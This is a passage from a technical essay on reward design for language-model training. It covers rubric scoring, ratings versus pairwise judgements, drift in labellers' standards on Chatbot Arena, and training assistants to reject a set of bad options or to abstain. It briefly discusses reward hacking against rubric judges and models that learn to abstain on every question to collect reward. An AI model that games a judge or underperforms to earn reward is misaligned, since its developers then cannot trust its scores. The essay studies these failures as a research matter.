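where each s is the score on one criterion. *EvoRubrics* (2026) also allows negative weights for faults, such as recommending the uninsured contractor.

The rubric is for grading the assistant's response, but its criteria can include a judgment about the user's options, such as "Advises against signing any of these quotes." If an expert has already decided that the roofing quotes are bad, the judge only has to check whether the response tells the homeowner so, which takes much less knowledge of roofs.

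Adding up points can hide a serious failure. An answer might explain all three prices, mention the rotten boards, suggest checking references and still tell the homeowner to hire the uninsured contractor. It could pass four of five criteria and score 0.8. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, gives partial credit for good features but cancels it if the judge confirms a serious error. A veto like this suits the homeowner's case better than a sum, because useful detail doesn't make up for recommending the uninsured contractor.

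Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from educational testing. An exam question that everyone answers correctly says little about who is a good student, and a criterion that nearly every response passes is similarly uninformative. The usual two-parameter model is

P(pass criterion i) = σ(aᵢ(q − bᵢ))

where q is the response's quality, bᵢ is the difficulty of the criterion and aᵢ is how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. A response that fails even the easy criteria gets a low q. In training a small Qwen model, the method scored 1.7 points higher on average than the usual sum of points, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on the hardest criteria in medicine and science. However, the quality it estimates is specific to each rubric, so the same q on a roofing rubric and a tax rubric may stand for different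 standards.

### How training can discard the rubric's verdict

Even when a rubric shows that every response fails, the training algorithm may use only how the responses compare with each other. Many of these projects use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates several responses to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Four answers scoring 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 then have the same effect on training as four scoring 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. If all four fail every criterion, their rewards are equal and they have no effect.

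*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) goes a step further and discards criteria that don't distinguish between the responses the model has just written. This makes sense if the aim is to learn from differences. But if all the answers to the homeowner recommend a quote, they all fail "advises against signing any of these quotes", so that criterion would be discarded.

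Average scores can also hide which criteria still fail. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run on 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-written criteria. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. Style and format improved most, while some criteria about content and facts were still not met.

Rubrics also depend on the judge marking them correctly. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which judges give high scores on a criterion to responses that lack the required information. If a judge made this error on all four answers to the homeowner, they would all seem to meet a criterion that none of them met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's total score as a proxy for quality, so people should check some of the passes here too.

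### Do ratings and comparisons agree?

An early experiment suggested that ratings of individual responses often disagree with choices between them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for individual responses and, separately, choices between pairs of the same responses. They checked whether the higher-rated response was also the one chosen. Ratings and choices disagreed in about 59% of 500 comparisons by people and 58% of 42,000 by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI model.

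Most of these disagreements were mild. In 45% of the human comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14% of the human comparisons and 9% of the model's. When both formats produced a winner from the human labels, it was the same response about two-thirds of the time. Much of the conflict between formats may be ordinary noise, because people who compared the same pair agreed with one another only 63% of the time (counting cases where just one of them chose a tie as half an agreement).

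The evaluation format also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the results with an older model's answers, the comparison-trained system improved on the starting model by 11 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5. When people rated answers separately, the gains were about 4 and 5 points, respectively. A developer who tests only with comparisons may underestimate the benefit of training on ratings.

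In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked labellers to rate each of two responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and other qualities, and then choose between them. The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. This is much closer agreement than Bansal's team found, but the labellers could see both responses when they rated them, so the ratings weren't fully independent of the comparison. Wang's team also averaged the three most similar preference judgements for each pair, which removed some of the noise.

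Even so, when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, labellers consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The comparisons recorded differences too small to show up on a five-point scale.

The reward models trained on these data performed about equally well. On RewardBench, the best model trained on ratings scored 93.0 and the best trained only on comparisons scored 92.7. Training the rating model further on comparisons raised its score to 93.7. But RewardBench only tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, not whether it can detect that both are bad. The rating model's scores can indicate that both are bad because they mostly stay on the labellers' scale, recoded as 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful). A developer can therefore filter training data with a fixed cut-off, such as 3.

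### When small differences matter

Two more recent experiments with AI judges seem to conflict. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) favour separate scores in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They asked four open-weight models to judge pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of conversations. They then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering, with instructions to leave its facts and errors unchanged. This reversed about 35% of the pairwise verdicts but only 9% of those based on separate scores from 1 to 7.

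The 9% could partly reflect a judge that misses most differences between responses, since scores that rarely change also rarely reverse a verdict. A second test eases this concern. The researchers wrote responses that broke one, two or three checkable formatting rules and made them sound assertive. Judges became much less accurate when they compared such a response with one that followed all the rules, especially if the assertive response broke only one or two, but they remained about as accurate as before when they scored the responses separately.

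Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that comparing responses worked better than scoring each one separately. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of responses to Chatbot Arena prompts, both by scoring each response from 0 to 100 and by choosing between the two. Landesberg measured how much of the possible gain over picking at random each method recovered, where 100% is as good as always picking the response with the higher reference score.

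| Method | Ties | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Pairwise choice | 3.9% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of the pairs, GPT-5 gave both responses the same score when it rated them separately, although their reference scores differed. When it had to compare the two, it nearly always chose one, and it was right 78.5% of the time. It could often tell which response was better but still scored them equally, partly because it used only about 20 of the 101 available values.

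The advantage is probably smaller in practice. The 7,000 pairs included 500 in which one response was deliberately bad, which raised the recovery figures. In a stricter test, where the judge had to choose the best of four responses within a fixed budget, full pairwise comparison did worse than separate scoring. Results also depend on the judge. With the newer GPT-5.2 as judge, separate scores alone recovered 69% of the possible gain on a sample of 500 prompts with four responses each.

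Both teams found, on different material, that judges often give two responses the same score when rating them separately but almost always pick a winner when comparing them. When Tripathi and colleagues gave judges two responses that followed every instruction equally well, separate scores tied 85–93% of the time, while pairwise comparisons ended in a tie only 2–7% of the time. Ties were correct in that test, but many of the ties in Landesberg's data were mistakes because one response was better.

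Suppose two answers both give the homeowner sound advice, but only one adds a conditional ranking. Separate scoring may give both a 6, while a comparison will probably identify the better one. If both instead recommend the uninsured contractor, one more confidently than the other, separate scoring gives both a 2. A comparison may favor the more confident one, and it doesn't record that both are bad.

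*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that separate scores and pairwise verdicts conflict more when responses are close in quality. The study tested 13 AI judges on sets of six answers. GPT-5-Chat's scores and verdicts agreed 78% of the time when the answers came from six models of very different ability, but only 42% of the time when all six came from one model. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning are usually closer to the second case, because they compare responses from a single assistant.

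Landesberg also found that about 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores, and 81% of the variation in the reference scores, was between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 within prompts. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.53 between GPT-5's average score for each prompt and the reference average. GPT-5 was therefore better at recognising prompts where all the responses were poor than at picking the best response to a given prompt. Recognising those prompts is the more useful skill for deciding whether a best-of-N winner is worth sending.

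### Using both kinds of judgement

Some of the ties come from rounding. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) has AI judges score on a finer scale, then averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. If a judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a 5, the response gets 4.4 instead of 4. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, the method reduced conflicts between scores and comparisons from 23% to 15%. Separate scores can become more precise and still indicate how good each response is.

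A fixed rubric can make comparisons more consistent. When Feng and colleagues had each judge write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair of answers, the judges' verdicts changed with the order of the answers 16% less often. Before that, the judges had apparently been changing their criteria from pair to pair.

A developer who collects both ratings and comparisons can still lose information about how good each response is on its own when combining them. Wang and colleagues built their strongest reward model by starting with one trained on ratings, training it further on comparisons, and amplifying the resulting changes. The final model has no meaningful zero, and its scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. A developer who needs both kinds of judgement could keep the two models separate, using the comparison model to choose the best of 16 answers to the homeowner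 and the rating model to decide whether to send it.

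## How the standard for an acceptable answer moves

A rating model that decides whether to send the homeowner an answer applies the standard its labellers had when they rated answers. If people now expect more, it will send answers they find unacceptable. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (November 2026), Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu report that visitors to Chatbot Arena became steadily more likely to reject answers from models that hadn't changed.

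### Votes on unchanged models

Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare answers from two models and can choose either answer, "tie" or "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because it is difficult to hold so many different people to one grading rubric. They offered "tie" and "both are bad" to visitors who were unsure, leaving each visitor to decide what counts as bad.

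Between May 2023 and mid-August 2024, 17.0% of about 1.8 million votes were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied the 1,260,967 votes in which both models were fixed versions, either dated releases such as gpt-4-0613 or models with published weights such as Llama 2 70B. They left out votes involving names such as gemini-pro, because the company could change the model behind the name.

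In their model of a vote, the voter sees answers of quality q(A) and q(B) and has an acceptance threshold r. She rejects both answers if

max(q(A), q(B)) < r

This is the rule for turning down all the homeowner's quotes, applied to responses. With the same two models, a voter will reject both answers more often if her threshold rises, or if she reads more closely and notices more faults, which lowers q. She will also reject both more often if the answers themselves get worse, for instance because people ask harder questions. The researchers call a voter pickier in either of the first two cases, which their data can't tell apart.

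They compared each pair of models with itself over time by fitting

chance of "both are bad" = α(pair) + β × months since May 2023

Each of the 2,231 pairs has its own α, which absorbs how good its two models are, so β reflects only how verdicts on the same pair change. They fitted the same equation to the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Average | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 only |
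|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Stronger model wins, when one answer wins | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

The extra rejections replaced votes for a winner, not ties. Visitors cast 92% of these votes in 2024, over seven and a half months in which rejections of the same pair of models rose by about 14 points. Among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share stayed level over the same months, give or take 2 points. Visitors had become harder to satisfy without changing how they ranked the models. The 2023 results are less consistent, with the stronger model's share falling by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when the site had few votes and few models.

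The long-run trend is also less certain than you might expect from the number of votes. The typical vote came from a pair that visitors judged for only about two months, so the trend combines many short, overlapping records. Among pairs with at least six months of votes, rejections rose by 1.10 points a month. The clearest evidence comes from 14 pairs that visitors judged at least 50 times both in mid-2023 and in 2024. Rejections rose in all 14 pairs, and the overall rate rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, although the later votes came on average only about five months after the earlier ones.

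That shift is large for anyone using a fixed cut-off. In Rho and Lee's formula, labellers reject two responses that each score 1 about 15.5% of the time, and two that each score 0.5 about 23.3% of the time. A rise in rejections from 15.5% to 23.3% therefore corresponds to a half-point drop in every score. If a response dropped from 0.25 to −0.25, the share of labellers who would accept it on its own would fall from 56% to 44%.

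### Old voters and new ones

Ratings of an unchanged product often fall because the people rating it change. Early buyers, for example, tend to like a product more than later ones do. Arena's log contains a scrambled identifier for each voter, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu could check whether a change in voters explained the rise in rejections. Among 24,508 identifiers whose votes spanned at least a month, rejections of the same pair rose by 1.90 points a month. When votes on the same pair came from the same identifier more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, with a margin of error of about 1.3.

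Newcomers also started out harsher. By August 2024, an identifier's first recorded vote on a given pair was 11.6 percentage points more likely to be a rejection than in May 2023.

However, the identifiers come from network addresses rather than accounts, so everyone in an office may share one, and a regular visitor who moves house will look like a newcomer. Some of the apparent change within a voter may therefore come from different people on one network. This makes the evidence about who became harsher less certain, but it doesn't affect the overall rise.

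### Harder prompts, different servers and a new page

The same models would have failed more often if people had started asking harder questions. A language model tagged every prompt for features such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. The trend was 1.63 points a month after adjusting for these tags, language, code and maths, and it was 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts with no follow-up questions.

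The log doesn't contain the text of the prompts, so subtler changes in them could still explain part of the rise. The researchers estimate that unmeasured features would have to bring the explained share of the variation in votes to about 23% to cancel the trend, assuming they shifted over time as much as the measured features did. That is about twelve times the share the measured features explain, but the ratio is less reassuring than it sounds because that share is only 2%.

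A fixed model may also behave differently if its host changes its hidden instructions or limits the length of its answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu checked 40 models for signs of this in answer length, and only eight passed a strict test of stability. Llama 3 70B's answers grew by about 6% a month. In pairs of stable models, rejections rose by 1.16 points a month, less than the overall rise. Changes made by hosts could therefore account for some of the overall rise, though these pairs also cover different models and periods.

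Arena's programmers changed the voting page 56 times. Between changes, rejections rose by 1.03 points a month when every change is counted and by 2.61 when only the eleven major ones are. Rejections jumped no more at the major changes than at arbitrary dates. Voters probably did become pickier, but the rate depends a good deal on how one measures it.

### Why people might expect more

Chen, Zheng and Zhu favour an explanation based on Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, in which people judge a thing against a reference point built up from everything of its kind they have experienced. Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory similarly holds that the label people give a thing depends on where it falls among the others they have seen. An answer that was better than most of those a visitor had seen in 2023 might be below average among those she had seen a year later, and she might start calling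 it bad.

Arena as a whole fits this account. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical model from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 20.6% of all votes in August 2024, compared with 19.4% in May 2023. Psychologists call a similar pattern in happiness the "hedonic treadmill", in which people get used to improvements and end up about as satisfied as before.

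The data don't show that better AI caused the harsher verdicts. The average strength of Arena's models rose in almost a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data equally well. The researchers also checked whether voters became harsher just after seeing a strong model, and found no such effect. One would expect this result if the reference point moves slowly, but also if AI progress had nothing to do with the harsher verdicts.

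In a parallel from speech research, Le Maguer, King and Harte's *Back to the Future* (2022) had listeners rate speech synthesisers from 2013 alongside modern ones. The old systems' mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings, was a full point lower than in 2013. Nine years of better synthetic speech may have raised listeners' expectations, but hearing better voices in the same test could also have lowered the scores. Ratings can also drift upwards, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite research on an online labour market where average scores rose sharply without a matching rise in the quality of the work.

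### Correcting for the drift

If verdicts on all models drift together, a developer can measure the drift on some models and subtract it from the results of others. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tried this on 18 fixed models with at least 10,000 votes each. Rejections in pairs that included these models rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and without a correction, 17 of the 18 would have seemed to be getting worse. For each model, they estimated the monthly changes from pairs that didn't include it and subtracted them from its results. The average trend fell to 0.19 points a month, though three models still showed a significant rise and one a significant fall.

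Suppose labellers reject 15% of a company's roofing answers in January and 22% in June. If their rejection rate for a fixed set of reference answers also rises by 6 points, a stricter standard would account for six of the seven points, and only one could come from a change in the company's answers. Subtracting the same amount for every model is rather crude, but on Arena the weakest, middle and strongest thirds of pairs drifted at similar rates, between 1.63 and 1.76 points a month.

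The correction works for any cause of drift that affects all models alike. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the voters had changed, since harder prompts could also have hurt every model. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest using saved answers to fixed prompts as a stricter reference, because then neither the question nor the answer can change.

Leaderboards use a different kind of anchor. According to LMArena's 2025 post *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the site can hold an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at a score of 1114 so that scores from different periods are comparable. The scores are relative, and the anchor only sets their reference point, so Mixtral would still score 1114 even if visitors came to find all its answers unacceptable.

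### Since August 2024

The study's data end in August 2024, and rejections have since become rarer on Arena. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk on the site's data, Gostev (2026) looks at votes between the top 25 models. Visitors rejected both answers in about 17–20% of these votes before reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. The share fell to about 12% after OpenAI released the first of these models, o1, and later to about 9%. On software prompts from experts, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. It fell less in medicine, finance and law.

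Standards may still be rising despite these figures. The models in the comparison kept changing, and their answers may have improved faster than expectations rose. Gostev says that people's prompts and expectations have both shifted, and thinks this is why rejections on some quantitative tasks went up again for a time.

LMArena's redesign in May 2025 makes newer votes harder to compare with older ones. Visitors can now vote several times in one conversation, and about 30% of votes are follow-ups. After a "both are bad" vote, LMArena passes each rejected answer to one of the next two models as context, so one failure can affect the next vote. Repeating the fixed-pair comparison with only the first vote from each conversation would better test whether standards are still rising.

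### Prompts, people and recent examples

The threshold also varies at any one time. Frick and colleagues trained a language model to read a prompt and predict a score for each of 130 models on that prompt. With the imaginary bad model's score fixed at zero, the probability that a voter rejects both answers follows Rho and Lee's formula, except that it uses each model's score on the prompt instead of a score for each response. If every model scores low on a prompt, either the models are bad at it or the people who write such prompts are hard to please. We can't tell which from the votes. The difference doesn't affect vote predictions, but it matters to a developer deciding whether to improve the assistant or adjust the threshold.

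Experienced voters are stricter. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that, among votes cast in the same month, those from identifiers with at least ten earlier votes were 2.6 points more likely to be rejections. A developer who replaces experienced labellers with new ones might therefore see acceptance rise even though the assistant has not improved.

Labellers' standards can also depend on what they have seen recently. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a series of dots. As blue dots gradually became rarer, people began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening. Labellers who see fewer and fewer terrible answers might similarly start to call mediocre ones terrible.

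Medical studies suggest that this depends on feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, online volunteers judged images of skin lesions. When disease was rare and they learned after each image whether they were right, they became less willing to report it, and this caution carried over into the next set of images. Without feedback, they showed at most a weak tendency the other way. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* also describes rarity shifting people's judgements of cancerous blood cells in either direction. Labellers who judge open-ended answers seldom learn whether they were right, so Levari's result probably describes them better. If a developer regularly corrects them against an answer key, the effect could reverse.

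### How a reject button changes the comparison

Letting labellers reject every response may change which one they prefer. Parker and Schrift (2011), in *Rejectable Choice Sets*, argue that shoppers who can decline every product ask which ones are acceptable as well as which is best, and that this can change their choices even if nobody declines. These shoppers tended to consider each product as a whole instead of comparing products feature by feature. They also gave more weight to features they could understand without comparing products, and to those close to the minimum they needed.

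A labeller who has to pick between two answers to the homeowner might compare them line by line and prefer the one with the clearer layout. If she can reject both, she may first ask whether each answer would keep the homeowner out of trouble. A missing warning about the uninsured contractor could then count for more than the layout.

Rho and Lee's formula doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that the odds between two responses are the same with or without a reject button. Brazell and colleagues found little systematic difference in their two studies of shoppers, so the effect may depend on what people are choosing between. A developer could test this by showing the same pairs to two groups of labellers and giving only one group the button. If the groups' preferences differ, she shouldn't pool comparisons from before and after she added the button.

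### Keeping labels comparable

The easiest precaution is to store with every label the date, the version of the guidelines, and the buttons the labeller had. If the developer later finds that the standard has moved, they can adjust the older labels or leave them out.

She can measure how the standard moves by mixing the same saved responses into the labellers' work every month. Responses near the threshold are the most useful, because one that everybody already rejects would also be rejected under a stricter standard. She could also give some of them to labellers who haven't seen them before, since those who have may repeat a verdict they remember.

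The guidelines should define "acceptable". The question "Would you send this answer to the homeowner, or pay an adviser to write one?" leaves less room for drift than "Is this answer bad?" Chen, Zheng and Zhu mention work by Nikhil Garg and Ramesh Johari suggesting that redefining the levels of a rating scale can counter this kind of drift. They also recommend asking for a forced choice and a separate verdict on acceptability, so that a change in either can be seen separately.

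A developer should correct for only some of the drift in the standard. For example, if homeowners now expect an assistant to check whether a contractor is insured, an old label that accepted an answer without that check is out of date. The developer needs the fixed standard to tell whether the assistant has changed, and the current one to decide which answers to send. A stricter standard for answers doesn't justify rejecting more roofing quotes, because the threshold for quotes still depends on the tarpaulin and the other roofers.

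An AI judge avoids gradual drift only as long as the judge stays the same. LMArena uses a language model to sort prompts into categories, and in 2025 it replaced Llama 3 70B with DeepSeek-V3. The share of prompts in the "instruction following" category dropped, largely because the new model applied the label more selectively. Before replacing a judge of responses, a developer should have the old and new judges score the same reference set, so that she doesn't mistake the new judge's strictness for a decline in the assistant's quality.

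## Training an assistant to reject a list of options

Once labellers have recorded that two responses are bad, the developer has to decide how to train on that verdict. Suppose answer A tells the homeowner to hire the uninsured contractor because he is cheap, and answer B tells her to hire the crew that would shingle over rotten boards. A is slightly less bad. Common training methods do quite different things with this pair:

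| Method | What the data record | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the pair | Nothing | None |
| Direct preference optimisation | A beats B | Widens the gap in A's favour |
| Tie loss | A and B are equal | Narrows any gap that training has opened |
| KTO | Thumbs down for both | Makes both less likely |
| Outside-option loss | "Neither" | Lowers both reward-model scores, to below zero if labellers keep rejecting |
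| Edited response | A labeller's own answer, C, beats A, and A beats B | Makes C more likely relative to both |

Suppose that before training, the assistant recommends the uninsured contractor 50% of the time, the crew 30% and the expensive contractor 19%, and rejects all three quotes 1% of the time. If 73% of labellers prefer the answer recommending the uninsured contractor to the one recommending the crew, and β is 1, direct preference optimisation aims to multiply the odds of the first answer over the second by 2.7. If the two answers keep their combined share of 80%, the uninsured contractor's share rises to about 65%.

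A tie loss does less damage. Chen and colleagues show that when two responses are evenly matched, the ideal assistant keeps the starting model's odds between them, which here are five to three. But the homeowner still gets one of the two bad answers 80% of the time.

### What replaces a bad response

KTO makes both answers less likely, but the two thumbs-down labels don't show what the assistant should say instead. If training removes A and B completely and the other answers keep their relative odds, the probability of recommending the expensive contractor, also a bad choice, rises from 19% to 95%, and the probability of rejecting every option rises from 1% to 5%. A real network won't redistribute the lost probability in exact proportion, but it will tend to favour answers that were already likely. A developer could label the new answers and train again, but the assistant might then switch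 to another poor answer, such as telling the homeowner to consider her priorities.

The outside-option loss has a similar limit, because lowering every score on a prompt equally leaves reinforcement learning unchanged. The lower scores help only if the reward model also gives a high score to a better answer and if the assistant sometimes writes that answer.

Asking a labeller to write the better answer solves this. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a version in which, for some prompts, labellers edited the response they had chosen. Meta then ranked the edited response above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one. In the homeowner's case, the labeller would have to change the conclusion and not just the wording. A labeller who starts from "hire the uninsured contractor" may correct the prices and add a warning but keep the recommendation, so the guidelines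 should state that an edit may reject every option.

Direct preference optimisation might not make a good answer more common, even when the training data includes one. It trains a model to widen the gap in probability between the preferred response and the other response. Afanasyev and Iov (2026) point out in *SLIME* that a model can do this while making the preferred response less likely, as long as the other response becomes less likely still. Their method adds a term that directly rewards a high probability for the preferred response, and they report better results than direct preference optimisation on two general benchmarks, using models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The drop in probability matters more for list rejection than for most behaviours, because the preferred response may start at only 1%.

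A developer probably doesn't need many examples of good answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO could match direct preference optimisation with up to 90% fewer desirable examples.

### Building matched lists

To teach the assistant when to reject, a developer needs lists that differ in whether they contain an acceptable option and in little else. She could add a fourth quote to the homeowner's list, a sound repair from an insured firm for $600, which the homeowner should accept. Removing that quote gives back the original list, which she should reject. For each list, the developer writes three responses, or has a model write them, and labellers compare them directly. They should rank them like this:

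| Response | List with the $600 quote | List without it |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best quote listed | Best | Worst |
| Rejects the list and gives no ranking | Worst | Middle |
| Rejects the list, then ranks the quotes in case she must choose | Middle | Best |

Picking and rejecting each win on one list and lose on the other, so the assistant can't do well by always rejecting. Suppose training shifts the score gap between rejecting and picking by t on every list, whatever the list contains. The loss for one pair from each list is

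−log σ(t) − log σ(−t)

This is smallest at t = 0, where it is 1.39, and rises to 1.63 at t = 1. If the data instead had nine all-bad lists for every good one, the best shift would be 2.2, and the average loss would fall by more than half even though the assistant had learned to reject lists without learning anything about roofs.

If only a tenth of real users' lists are all bad, an assistant trained on equal numbers of good and all-bad lists will reject too readily when it can't tell which kind it has. The developer can correct for this by raising the confidence she requires before the assistant rejects a list, or by adding more good lists late in training.

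The matched lists should also keep the assistant from learning shortcuts. If every good list has four quotes and every bad one has three, the assistant can count quotes instead of judging them. The developer should therefore include good lists with three quotes, made by removing a bad quote instead of the good one. In other pairs, she should keep the quotes the same and change the outside option. For example, if the tarpaulin is failing, the homeowner should sign the expensive quote that she would otherwise turn down. An assistant that has only learned to dislike high prices will get this wrong.

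Removing the best option doesn't always leave a list that should be rejected. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite an exam question whose answer is "a fetus". Without that answer, "an embryo" looks close enough to be right, because it is the stage just before. They used GPT-4o to screen out such questions, and its verdicts agreed with people's on 72.4% of a sample of 200. Since the verdicts differed on more than a quarter of the sample, people should check at least the questions whose remaining options are close to acceptable.

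### Results from "none of the above" training

Tam and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this recipe. They started with exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, and made three versions of each. One was the original, one replaced the right answer with "None of the above", and one replaced a wrong answer with it. Llama 3 8B wrote eight answers to each version, and the researchers kept only questions with both right and wrong answers among the eight. They used right answers for imitation training and right–wrong pairs for direct preference optimisation. The baseline was the same model fine-tuned on ordinary questions. They also tested all three on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions:

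| Test | Baseline | Imitation | Direct preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original questions | 63.2% | 62.5% | 63.6% |
| MMLU, "none" is right | 28.5% | 49.5% | 57.7% |
| MMLU, "none" is wrong | 64.1% | 55.0% | 54.7% |
| GPQA, "none" is right | 18.2% | 24.2% | 38.9% |
| GPQA, "none" is wrong | 39.0% | 34.9% | 30.0% |

Training on pairs doubled accuracy when "none" was right, and the gain carried over to a benchmark the model hadn't trained on. It also lowered accuracy by about nine points on both benchmarks when "none" was an option but wrong. Some of that loss comes from rejecting correct answers too often, but some is probably the loss of an accidental advantage the baseline had. The baseline avoided choosing "none", so when "none" replaced a wrong answer, it effectively had only three options to guess from.

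Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often every option is bad. On MMLU, training on pairs raised accuracy by 29.2 points when "none" was right and lowered it by 9.4 points when one of the listed options was right, so it improves overall accuracy if "none" is right in more than about 24% of questions. On GPQA, the threshold is about 30%. Users' lists may well be all bad less often than that, but the two kinds of mistake are seldom equally serious. Needlessly asking for another roofing quote costs the homeowner $40, while hiring the uninsured contractor costs her $500.

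"None of the above" was also listed among the answers whenever it could be chosen. The homeowner's list doesn't include that option, so the assistant has to think of rejecting the whole list without being reminded that it can. Training should include lists like hers.

### Setting the reward for picking and rejecting

Reinforcement learning can teach the same behaviour if an expert or a program can mark each decision. Suppose a right pick earns R, a wrong pick costs L and rejecting earns zero. If the chance of a right pick is q, picking earns qR − (1 − q)L on average. It pays to pick when

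q > L / (R + L)

With +4 for a right pick and −1 for a wrong one, the threshold is 0.2. With +1 and −1 it is 0.5, and with +1 and −4 it is 0.8. So the developer can choose the threshold by deciding how bad a wrong pick is.

*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) put the scores +4, −1 and 0 in the prompt as part of a test and did no training with them. Changing the penalty to 0.5 or 2 moves the threshold to 0.11 or 0.33, but it barely changed how often models chose an invalid answer. On questions that GPT-5-mini reliably solved when the right answer was included, it chose an invalid answer about 13% of the time at all three penalties when the right answer was missing. A model that knows the right answer is missing should reject the options at any of these thresholds, so GPT-5-mini's remaining errors probably came from failing to notice this, which a different penalty wouldn't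 fix.

Rejecting also earns zero whether the assistant has found that all the options are bad or just doesn't know which one is good. Suppose at most one of two quotes is sound, and the assistant gives each a 45% chance of being the sound one. Under the +1, −1 and 0 rule, picking loses 0.1 on average, so the assistant does best to reject, even though it is 90% sure that one quote is sound. If it instead gives each quote a 5% chance, it should also reject, so it gains nothing from working out which situation it is in. An assistant that always rejects also never scores below zero.

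The developer can fix this by adding "I can't tell" as a separate answer that earns zero. Rejection then earns +1 on an all-bad list and −1 on a list with a good option. If there is a 10% chance that every option is bad, rejecting would lose 0.8 on average, so the assistant should say that it can't tell. If the chance is 90%, rejecting would earn 0.8 on average, so the assistant should reject. In general, if a right rejection earns B and a wrong one loses M, rejecting beats "I can't tell" when the chance that every option is bad exceeds M/(B + M). The developer can easily apply this reward to matched lists because she knows which ones she removed the good option from.

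### Training models to abstain

There is more evidence on rewarding models for saying "I don't know", and it shows that a model can easily end up giving that answer to every question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports training models on multiple-choice medical questions with different rewards for abstaining. A small Granite model never abstained when the reward was −0.5, abstained on 7% of questions at −0.25, and abstained on every question at 0.3. At 0.3, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters abstained on 41% of questions and cut its wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, so a reward that works for one model can evidently be too high for another.

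*KARL* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) traces excessive abstention to the groups of answers that reinforcement learning compares. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining scores above average in these groups, so the model learns to abstain before it has learned to answer. In some runs, it ended up abstaining on everything.

In their method, abstaining earns +1 only if none of the model's sampled answers to the question is right. If at least one is right, abstaining costs as much as a wrong answer. For the first stage of training, part of the data rewards only right answers and gives nothing for abstaining, which encourages the model to keep trying. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on open questions and also tested it on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test:

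| Training reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for right answers only | 82.4% | 0.0% | 17.6% |
| +1 right, 0 abstain, −1 wrong | 71.9% | 18.1% | 10.0% |
| KARL | 80.0% | 9.1% | 10.9% |

Compared with rewarding only right answers, the fixed three-way reward reduced wrong answers by 7.6 points but also reduced right answers by 10.5 points. KARL reduced wrong answers by 6.7 points and right answers by only 2.4. An older method, which trained the model to imitate "I don't know" answers, abstained on 87.8% of these questions.

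On the open questions it trained on, the model got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong with KARL, compared with 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong with the fixed reward. Which result is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

Other researchers make the reward for abstaining fall smoothly as the model's success rate on a question rises. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, *TIAR* (2026) derives a reward of 1 − 2p, which runs from +1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a base reward of 1 − p, with p measured before this stage of training, and lowers it when the model abstains more often than expected across a batch.

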